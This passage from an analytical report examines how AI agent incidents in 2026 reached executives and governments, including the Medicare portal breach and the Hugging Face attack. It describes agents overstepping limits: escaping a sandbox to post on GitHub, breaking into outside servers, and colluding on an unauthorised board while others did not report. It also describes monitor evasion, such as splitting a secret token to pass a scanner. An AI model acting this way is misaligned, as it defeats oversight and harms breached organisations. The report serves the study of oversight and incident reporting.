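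Monitors that judge one action at a time have another weakness, which OpenAI found through internal use of a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the model, which was built to work alone for very long periods. While a small number of staff were using it, it began to do things that the company's earlier tests had not revealed.

In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post the results of a programming contest only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing website. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour looking for a way out of its restricted environment, found one, and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in later record entries.

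In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting a password-like token in its code. The model split the token into two disguised pieces that the program rejoined when it ran, so the full token no longer appeared in the code being scanned. Each step could look acceptable to a monitor that checked it in isolation. But the model stated its purpose in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning, so anyone who read the whole transcript would have known what it was doing.

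OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It trained the model to retain instructions for longer, and built a monitor that checks the model's entire sequence of actions. If the monitor detects a possible attempt to get around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI then restored limited access, and wrote several weeks later that it had seen no serious evasion since.

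To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out. In another, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' computers. OpenAI seems to have rated these misses partly by the harm they caused, as English hospitals do when they label a nearly fatal dose "no harm". A leader deciding whether to keep using the model would want to know what the command could have done.

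OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less, aiming not to weaken protection. The company does not say how many sessions the monitor reads, how often it raises an alert, or how many alerts are false, so outsiders cannot calculate its precision or tell whether the adjustment succeeded.

The alert goes to the user of the session, who is a sensible first recipient because she is available at once and knows what the model was supposed to do. But she also wants the task finished and can dismiss the alert, which puts her in a position like that of Tirole's engineer. Somebody with authority over the whole project did learn enough to pause it, though OpenAI does not say who that was or how long the news took to reach them. A company could rely less on users by sending a copy of each alert, with the user's decision, to someone outside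 her team. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, says that the attack on Hugging Face had made stronger monitoring more urgent.

A company that relies on a monitor also has to test it. It can mix transcripts containing known violations with ordinary ones and count how many the monitor flags. This shows what share of the known violations the monitor misses, which the company cannot learn by counting alerts.

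### Summaries of summaries

Even the flagged transcripts may be too many for a manager to read. A company can have a model summarise each transcript in a sentence, group similar sentences, describe each group, and write a one-page report from the descriptions. This helps with the last of the five steps, understanding in time. The report can also show totals that no single transcript contains, such as forty long contracts signed in one night.

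However, March and Simon's uncertainty absorption happens again at each stage, so a doubt expressed in one transcript is unlikely to reach the manager.

Anthropic used a similar method to study its customers' agents. Claude rated the risk of 998,481 tool calls on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers grouped similar calls and calculated each group's average risk. These averages can hide rare high-risk calls. For example, a group of 999 routine payments rated 1 and one disastrous payment rated 10 would have an average of 1.009 and appear safe.

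The researchers also left out groups with too few calls or too few customers, which is reasonable in a study of general patterns. In a report to a company's leaders, the same rule would remove an action that only one agent had taken, which may well be the one they need to hear about.

Errors at an early stage can also make the final report more reassuring. Anthropic reports that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. When its staff checked Claude's ratings by hand, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits, but a manager who received only the 73% figure would not know that.

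The researchers could not always tell real actions from exercises. The riskiest groups included attempts to build hidden routes for stealing access keys, with an average risk of 6.0, but Anthropic believes many of these were security tests. It also could not confirm whether financial trades went through. A company that summarises its own agents' work can check this by comparing the report with its bank account.

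Some of this loss is avoidable. The report can give the highest risk in each group next to the average, list every irreversible action separately, and link each claim to the transcripts behind it so that a manager can check a few at random. This would also give her some protection if, as researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate, an attacker gets an agent to present a harmless-looking summary to a reviewer who is used to trusting it.

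### What organisations say about their agents

In October 2026, Help Net Security reported on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. So more than two in five of those who claimed visibility did not say they could see and audit every action.

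The two answers are compatible, since a company may know which databases an agent can open without knowing what it did there. A chief executive who asks whether the company knows what its agents are doing will usually be told "yes", but she would learn more by asking to see everything one agent did on a particular day.

Other answers suggest that companies are delegating to AI before they are ready. About 70% of respondents said they let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Three in four organisations had had at least one security problem or warning sign involving AI in the past year. About a quarter had seen an agent connect to a system without security approval, and similar shares had seen one reach data it should not have had access to or start an action nobody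 had approved.

The true shares are probably higher because, as with drug errors in hospitals, a company can report only the problems that it notices.

Help Net Security does not name the survey's sponsor. The only expert it quotes is Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software that limits which computer systems can connect to each other. The article recommends similar limits. If Illumio paid for the survey, it had a commercial interest in showing that companies lack them.

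Elsayed and Jones, who both work for the AI governance company Credo AI, also report a survey of 370 executives involved in governing AI. Of these, 80.2% rated automatic safeguards that block agents from breaking company policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of clear audit trails. Credo AI sells software for this purpose, so it too benefits from such answers. The figures also measure what executives want, which can differ from what they have. In the survey of 1,100 people, only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls. Nandakumara says companies put off defining such limits because they are hard to write and nobody wants to disrupt a useful agent.

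Neither survey's published figures show how often news of an agent's action reaches a chief executive or a board. Elsayed and Jones come closest to addressing this when they suggest that an inventory of agents could serve as a dashboard for chief information officers. The inventory would show, for example, that a company has 3,000 agents and that 200 of them are high-risk, but not that one of them had signed forty contracts overnight.

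### Oversight at machine speed

Reid and colleagues warn that agents can overload human oversight. Suppose a company's 500 agents each take an action every ten seconds, or 180,000 actions an hour between them. In Anthropic's data, about 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, requiring human approval for every irreversible action would produce 1,440 requests an hour. If each request takes a minute to read, the company needs 24 reviewers working without a break. With only three, the backlog grows by 1,260 requests an hour until either the agents are left idle or the reviewers stop reading the requests.

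Companies mostly respond by asking people for approval less often. Microsoft argues that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. Anthropic opposes laws that would require people to approve every action, and says what matters is whether people can monitor agents effectively and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the arithmetic supports its position. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes the change as a move from giving commands to allocating attention.

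Software can better address the speed problem by stopping the agent first and asking a person afterwards. A framework from IBM proposes slowing the agent's use of tools, then cutting off its access to sensitive resources, and finally shutting it down. A slow reviewer then delays work, but the agent does no further harm while it waits. False alarms become more disruptive because each one halts useful work, and a pause at the wrong moment can itself do damage. A pause also doesn't reverse what has already happened, as OpenAI found when other contestants copied its model's method.

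Companies can also reduce the number of irreversible actions. If an agent's orders stay in a pending file until the next morning, one person can review 200 similar orders as a group and look closely at the three that differ. This is slower, but a packaging company can usually accept an overnight delay in its box orders.

Another proposal is to give agents more freedom as they perform well. But a clean record may only mean that nobody noticed the problems, and past safety does not guarantee future safety. The space shuttle had a record of safe flights before the Challenger disaster. A company that uses this approach should tighten its rules again whenever it changes the underlying model.

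All these measures assume that the company controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems where one organisation governs every agent, shared platforms with agreed rules, and the open internet, which has no central authority. On a shared platform, the packaging company's chief executive can pause her own agent but not the supplier's, and she may be unable to see its log. She would then learn what the supplier's agent did only if the supplier noticed and told her, so the two companies need to agree beforehand what each must report to the other and how soon.

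## When leaders learned of the 2026 AI agent incidents

In June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI got into an Australian government server without permission. The government did not notice, and the Prime Minister's office learned of it three months later only because OpenAI had sent an email. Agents built by Anthropic and Google also attacked outside systems that year, and the public did not learn of those attacks for months. These cases show where the news was delayed, although most of the dates come from the companies whose agents were responsible.

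### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, publishes statistics through an online portal. In November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline.

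The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and when that failed, it turned to the Medicare portal.

| Time (eastern Australia) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data. |
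| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach after a review of stored agent runs. |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Cybersecurity staff find the email in a "daily sweep" of the inbox. |
| 14 September | Staff begin to check whether the weakness is real. Their head, Garrett McDonald, gives other technology executives "an initial heads-up". |
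| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness. |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator know, nine days after the email. |
| 24 September (23 September in New York) | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach. |

News of the breach took about 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI emailed the Australian government. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports the company's explanation that it did not notify the government for three months because it was unaware of the breach. That explains at most 54 of the 83 days. OpenAI's security team knew about the breach for the other 29.

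The email reached Canberra in the middle of the night, when it was mid-morning in San Francisco. Staff were supposed to check the inbox daily, but the email sat there for more than 35 hours. They presumably overlooked it on Thursday or did not check that day, and a weekend followed soon after.

OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia treated it as one. Its staff worked carefully to confirm that the weakness existed, which took until Tuesday. But OpenAI had also written that its model had read internal files and created a small test file on the server. A minister would probably have wanted to know at once that a foreign company said its AI had been inside a government system, even before the tests were finished, but the staff left the political side of the matter until later.

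The news then went to the national cyber security centre, to a minister, and finally to Albanese, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report that draws on the BBC. In the tabled messages, government staffers worry that OpenAI will announce the breach before the government is ready. American nuclear operators would have had to call their regulator within four hours of planning such an announcement.

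The breach did limited damage. According to OpenAI, the agent got aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the company found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Leaders still had good reason to want to know, because the weakness remained open to anyone else who found it. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, published by the news aggregator HeadTopics, quotes the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, as saying that about two and a half years used to pass between someone detecting a weakness and someone exploiting it, and that AI had cut this to about 10 hours. If he is roughly right, 29 days was a long time for Services Australia not to know about the breach.

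### Why OpenAI waited

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October. One of the two reasons he gave for the delay was that "we wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

Waiting to confirm the facts has some merit. A company that announces an intrusion and then withdraws the claim wastes other people's time, and OpenAI's eventual email was more useful because OpenAI could say what the agent had apparently not touched. But Services Australia had its own server and could have helped establish the facts. The nuclear rule deals with this problem by requiring the operator to call within hours and again as it learns more. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had come to the same view and would now inform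 people "even with partial information".

His second reason was that staff "were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Lawrence Mulloy reasoned similarly when he kept the issue of the temperature of Challenger's joints at his own level. In the OpenAI case, people on both sides treated the incident as technical. OpenAI's technical staff wrote to Services Australia's technical staff, who told other technology executives, and for some days nobody in that chain was responsible for telling a minister.

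Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. The government therefore depended on the company to notice and report what its agent had done.

It is unclear when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, learned of the Medicare breach. Kanchwala reports in *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'* that by the end of July Altman had conceded that OpenAI's agents might have affected systems other than Hugging Face's. He certainly knew about the Medicare breach by 23 September, when Albanese spoke to him and complained about the delay. His security team had already documented the breach about six weeks earlier.

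HeadTopics reports that Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met Altman in September, about a week before the government formally learned of the breach. OpenAI's security team had known for roughly three weeks by then. If Altman also knew, he apparently did not tell Marles, one of the people who most needed the information. If he did not know, nobody had briefed OpenAI's chief executive before he met the deputy leader of a country whose server his company's agent had entered.

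The second possibility is quite plausible. OpenAI employees told the *New York Times* that Altman is not closely involved in security, and that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, make many of the daily decisions (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). Altman declined to appear before the committee (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*), so its members could not ask him in person.

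### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-known attack of the year became public much sooner, because the victim disclosed it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, during a test of their cyber skills. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, without naming a culprit. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the company's realisation that its own agents were probably responsible to 20 July. According to Forlini, OpenAI admitted in its report that it learned of the attack only afterwards because its monitoring of the agents and its alarms were poor.

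OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, published a *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test's scoring worked.

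With that much traffic, a monitor that flagged only one message in a thousand would have raised about 70 alerts, so the silence is unlikely to be bad luck. More likely, nothing was monitoring the board or nobody was receiving the alerts.

The agents did not make up for this by reporting each other. About 500 of them did not join the attack, but OpenAI only found out a week after it ended, so if any of them told a person, it made no difference. A conspiracy of 700 employees would have been very hard to keep secret. If each independently had a 1% chance of telling a manager, the chance that none of them would tell is 0.99^700, or about one in a thousand. Copies of one model do not decide independently, so having many of them gives a company little protection.

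The agent entered the Medicare portal 22 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the Medicare breach. If it had found the breach within three weeks, it would have had evidence that an agent in one of its tests would break into outside systems, and time to tighten its other tests before the attack.

Some of OpenAI's top executives had received a more general warning months before the attack. Frenkel and colleagues report that two employees emailed them, worried that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The *New York Times* saw the messages, so there is little doubt that the warning reached the executives. The employees, who spoke anonymously, are the source for the claim that no extra precautions followed.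 As with HealthCare.gov, better reporting from staff would not have helped much, because the executives had already been warned.

Their reply also suggests how much weight they gave a warning. Two employees were worried, no agent was known to have attacked anybody, and a delay would have had obvious downsides. An organisation that wants its leaders to respond differently has to decide beforehand what happens when staff report weak monitoring. For example, it could stop the test until someone outside the project has investigated.

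### Anthropic and Google

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The announcement came ten days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. In September, Google confirmed a May incident involving a Gemini model. According to Frenkel and colleagues, Google, Meta and Anthropic had all revealed by late September that their most advanced AI had escaped from tests and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge.

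| Incident | When it began | When the public heard | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three breaches | April | 30 July, from Anthropic | Three to four months |
| Google's Gemini | May | September, from Google | Three to five months |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | 24 September, from the Prime Minister | 97 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face | Five days |

The one quick disclosure came from a victim that had found the intrusion itself. The victim may have noticed it partly because the attack was so large. Hundreds of agents working together are much easier to spot than one that reads a few files and leaves.

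At the Australian hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company would have told the government about any breach "within a matter of days or sooner". The dates of April and 30 July are not enough to judge whether Anthropic reported its own breaches that quickly, because they do not show when it noticed each breach or when it told the organisation concerned.

Orr also said that Anthropic had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" after the Hugging Face attack and found no breach of an Australian government system. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the search was to recognise such a breach. Anthropic could test that by adding transcripts of known intrusions to the set it searches.

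### The Tumbler Ridge account

People can also review a warning and decide that it falls short of the threshold. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in western Canada. The case concerns how OpenAI's staff handled a monitor's alert about a user, and no AI agent was involved.

According to O’Leary (2026), a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, an automated system detected the account. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI decided the user had broken the rules and closed the account. It did not tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, its threshold for a referral.

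The recording and noticing steps therefore worked, but OpenAI stopped at the third step, recognition, because its threshold required signs that the user did not give. O'Leary writes that the company has since made its criteria more flexible, to cover people who may be about to commit violence but have not discussed a target, a method or a time with ChatGPT. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help to assess difficult cases. She writes that OpenAI would refer the account to the police under the new rules.

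She also writes that OpenAI began working with experts on the new criteria "several months ago", which suggests that it may have relaxed the threshold before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had banned under the old ones, but she mentions no such review in the letter. This precaution would have taken fairly little effort, since reviewers had already read these cases once. Any organisation that lowers an escalation threshold could do the same with its recently closed files.

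The banned user returned with a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat violators missed. OpenAI discovered the account after the Canadian authorities released the perpetrator's name, and reported it to the police. Closing an account may make a dangerous person harder to watch, because the company loses track of someone it had already identified.

A lower threshold will also refer more people who intend no harm to the police. O'Leary points out that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT. Suppose 50 of 500 million users are planning an attack, and the review refers 40 of them along with one in every 100,000 of the other users. The police would receive about 5,000 mistaken referrals as well as the 40 correct ones. That might be acceptable to a national police force that can dismiss most of them with a quick check, but it would be a serious intrusion for the people referred.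 Whoever sets the threshold has to consider their privacy as well as the time the police spend.

O'Leary's letter does not identify who made the decision in June 2025 or how senior they were, so it does not show whether anyone in OpenAI's leadership knew of the account before the shooting. The changes she lists include direct contacts with the Canadian police and regular reviews of the automated system's thresholds. None of them would bring a difficult case to the company's senior executives. That may be right, given the likely number of cases, but leadership would continue to learn of a wrong decision from the news.

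### Where the time went

The next table sets out the delay at each of the five steps in the cases with enough dates.

| Step | Medicare, at OpenAI | Medicare, in the Australian government | Hugging Face, at OpenAI | Tumbler Ridge, at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Immediate | Unclear | Immediate | Immediate |
| Noticing | Up to 54 days | 83 days until the email, then about 35 hours | Seven days after the attack ended | By June 2025 |
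| Recognition | By 12 August, in the same review | Four more days to confirm the weakness | The same day, 20 July | The reviewers saw a violation of the rules but no imminent threat |
| Sending | 29 days to Services Australia; unknown for Altman | About four more days to the Prime Minister's office | Unknown for senior executives | No referral before the shooting |
| Understanding in time | Too late to stop the agent | Five days before the announcement | Too late to stop the attack | Too late |

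The agents' records existed in both of OpenAI's agent cases, and noticing the incidents took the longest. The 29 days before the email are harder to blame on the technology, because people at OpenAI knew what had happened and were deciding whom to tell, much as they would have if an employee had broken into the portal.

### Searching old records

OpenAI found the Medicare breach through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". By October it was using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data for signs of misconduct. Information Age reports that the review used about 7,000 specialised processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. Pearlman adds that the search goes back to tests in November 2025.

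The company has told more than 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. If the review lasted 90 days at the same daily price, it would cost $45 million, or about $450,000 for each organisation notified so far. Many companies could not afford that, but most have far fewer records to search.

A company can review its agents' past actions only if it has kept the logs. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, it could not have found the Medicare breach on day 54, and Services Australia might still not know about it. Companies therefore need to keep agent logs for longer than they are likely to take to notice a problem. The 2026 incidents suggest keeping them for at least several months.

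People also need time to check the results. If the models wrongly flagged one run in 100,000, every billion runs would produce 10,000 false alarms. This checking may explain some of the time between the search and the emails, though Kwon did not give it as a reason.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many incidents its search has missed. OpenAI could estimate the number with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one search finds 80 incidents, and a second, independent search of the same runs finds 60, including 48 that the first also found. The first search then caught 80% of the incidents found by the second. If it caught the same share of all incidents, there were 100 in total. The two searches together found 92, so about 8 remain undiscovered.

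Two searches that used copies of the same model would overlap more. If the overlap were 57 instead of 48, the estimated total would drop to 84, and OpenAI would conclude that it had missed about one incident, however many that model could not detect. Reports from victims are a better second source, but a victim that noticed nothing, such as Services Australia, cannot report an incident.

### Alarms during the tests

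OpenAI has also tried to shorten the first delay. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitors models in real time during its tests, and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it is not meant to. He credited this monitoring with allowing OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours, compared with 83 days for the Medicare breach.

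A single case, reported by a company under heavy criticism, is weak evidence that the alarms work, although the outside government involved could contradict the company if the figure were wrong. OpenAI would be under more pressure to act quickly a week before a parliamentary hearing than in an ordinary month, so the next few notifications will be better evidence.

The alarm should go off if an agent leaves its test environment, as happened in the worst cases of 2026, but not if an agent does harm through a connection it has permission to use, as the packaging company's agent did when it signed forty contracts. The number of false alarms will largely determine whether people still read the alerts promptly in a year, and KBC's account of the hearing doesn't include it.

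The alarms don't determine whom to notify. Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify those affected immediately and use "all the right channels", so that several parts of a government hear at once. This would also help if a report went unread in one inbox. In Australia, a rule sending any report of an AI agent inside a government system straight to the responsible minister's office would have removed up to eight of the nine days.

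### Who supplies the dates

OpenAI is the only source for when it noticed the Medicare breach. "By 12 August" is the latest possible date, and somebody may have seen the first signs earlier. The company also decides when it counts as having known. An engineer might open an alert on a Monday, a colleague confirm it on Thursday and the security team write it up two weeks later, and a company could honestly give any of those dates. One that wants to appear prompt will tend to choose the last, because that shortens the apparent delay before it told others.

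For the same reason, a company's incident count includes only the incidents it has found and chosen to disclose. On 6 October, Altman said that OpenAI would disclose more cases of models acting without permission, but that none was as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). OpenAI had not finished its review, so he could speak only for the part it had completed.

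Outside investigators can correct some of this. METR's figures on the Hugging Face attack are more credible because METR saw OpenAI's internal records, but it needed OpenAI's permission to see them. Nolan (2026) concludes more broadly, in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and the three warn that their dismissal is frightening former colleagues (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information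 and that it remains committed to outside evaluators.

Outsiders cannot settle that dispute, but it could affect what employees tell OpenAI's leaders in future. Employees learn from what happens to colleagues, as Milliken's interviewees did, and can become more careful without knowing who was right. Even if the firings were justified, OpenAI would have to convince the remaining staff that they can investigate an embarrassing incident without risking their jobs.

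Governments have not supplied the missing information either. Australia published the 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare breach, including one on compulsory reporting, but withheld the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Senator Payman's request made public what Services Australia's cybersecurity team was doing at 2:12 on a Friday afternoon. OpenAI's internal emails are not public, so outsiders cannot find out what its staff did with the same news between 12 August and 10 September.

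## Laws and company policies that require leaders to be told

A director may escape blame for a problem if nobody told her about it, which gives her a reason not to ask. Courts and legislatures have tried to change this. Some rules make leaders liable if they fail to set up a way to be informed, while others require companies to report serious incidents to a government or to give staff a protected way to raise concerns.

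### Delaware's duty of oversight

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law determines what their directors owe shareholders. The state's courts developed a duty of oversight in cases where shareholders sued directors, and later an officer, on the company's behalf.

| Case | What went wrong | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Caremark (1996) | A healthcare company paid about $250 million after the government accused its staff of paying doctors to refer patients | Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about whether the company obeys the law |
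| Stone v. Ritter (2006) | The bank AmSouth paid $50 million in penalties because its staff had failed to report suspicious transactions | Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the Caremark standard, but ruled for the directors because the bank had a reporting system |
| Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) | Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people | The suit could go ahead, because the board had no system of its own for hearing about food safety |
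| Boeing (2021) | Two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people | The suit could go ahead, because no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and the board did not regularly discuss it |
| McDonald's (2023) | Shareholders alleged that the head of personnel had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment | Officers owe the duty too, mainly within their own area |

Under the test in Stone v. Ritter, directors breach the duty if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore the warnings ("red flags") it brings them. Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job and were not just careless. William Allen, the judge in Caremark, called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win with.

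Shareholders also have to present specific facts before they can question any witnesses. They mostly rely on board minutes and papers, which Delaware lets them inspect, though in 2025 the state largely limited inspections to formal documents. Blue Bell's managers had received repeated reports of listeria, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The directors replied that government inspectors visited the factories and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court did not accept this defence, because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream.

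Under this duty, ignorance is a poor defence for directors whose company had no system for reporting problems to them. But the rule on red flags can make ignorance safer, because a director who receives a warning and does nothing is in more legal danger than one who never received it. Directors are therefore safest when a reporting system exists but tells them nothing alarming. A board that receives reassuring slides every quarter, as Wells Fargo's did for a time, has much better evidence of good faith than Blue Bell's board had, even if it knows little more.

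In the McDonald's ruling, the judge reasoned that directors depend on officers for information, so officers must gather it and pass warnings up. An officer who knows of a serious violation in their own department and deliberately keeps it from the board can now be sued for doing so. The court later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded to the warnings they received.

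Directors seldom pay anything themselves. Insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the Boeing case and $240 million to settle a similar suit over Wells Fargo's sales practices. The prospect of a public lawsuit probably influences directors more than the money does.

All five cases concern human staff. A board that never asked about the AI agents running its company's main business would look a lot like Blue Bell's. However, the courts have applied the duty mainly to violations of law. In 2022, a Delaware court dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers, partly because the company itself had not broken the law. The forty contracts that the packaging company's agent signed overnight were also legal, so its directors would probably not be liable for failing to hear about them, even though the contracts cost $28.8 million.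 The directors' position would be weaker if the agent had broken the law, for example by breaking into a supplier's server.

### What AI laws require inside a company

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is more specific about who must be told and when. It applies to companies that train AI models using more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It covers developers of the most powerful models, but not a packaging company that uses one.

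A large developer must give employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of the most serious incidents a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company. It must send monthly updates on its investigation to the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding any officer or director accused in the report.

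This rule is unusual because it names the board as a recipient, so a manager who thinks a report unimportant cannot lawfully keep it from the directors. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law extends California's general protection for employees who disclose suspected violations of law. It also protects employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

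The quarterly rule covers only what these employees disclose through the channel. If a monitor or a search of old records reveals an incident, SB 53 does not specifically require anyone to tell the board. A disclosure made the day after a quarterly report could also go unreported for three months, about as long as news of the Medicare breach took to reach the Australian Prime Minister's office. That delay may be acceptable for a slowly developing problem, such as weak monitoring, but it is far too long when an agent is inside somebody's server.

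SB 53 sets faster deadlines for telling the government. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
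- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk by the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

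Only the fourth kind covers a near miss. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agent's conduct was of that kind, which is doubtful. OpenAI's security team knew of the breach by 12 August at the latest, so any required report would have been due within 15 days, by 27 August. That is two weeks before OpenAI emailed Australia, but the report would have gone to an office in California. The 15 days also start only at discovery, so the deadline would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach.

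Other laws and codes use different deadlines:

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another authority if lives are in danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The state government | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |

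Under the EU code, companies should also make a board committee or similar body responsible for overseeing the gravest risks. The code is voluntary guidance on complying with the EU's AI Act (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The paper argues that the Act suits agents poorly because lawmakers assumed that an AI system's risks stay fairly stable and that each company's role is clear. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" ones, such as some systems used in education or the courts. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. An agent that buys cardboard boxes would probably not be high-risk anyway, so neither SB 53 nor the AI Act would require anybody to tell the finance director about its contracts.

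### Whether deadlines produce useful reports

One objection to short deadlines is that companies will meet them with reports that contain almost nothing. A company could comply with SB 53 in half a page, since the state's form asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally.

A thin first report is still better than a thorough one that comes too late. OpenAI said it delayed telling Australia partly because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and a short form removes that excuse. SB 53's more serious weakness is that a developer that learns more after reporting "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to. Under the EU code, a developer should send further reports at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and then a final one. American nuclear operators also have to keep their regulator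 up to date.

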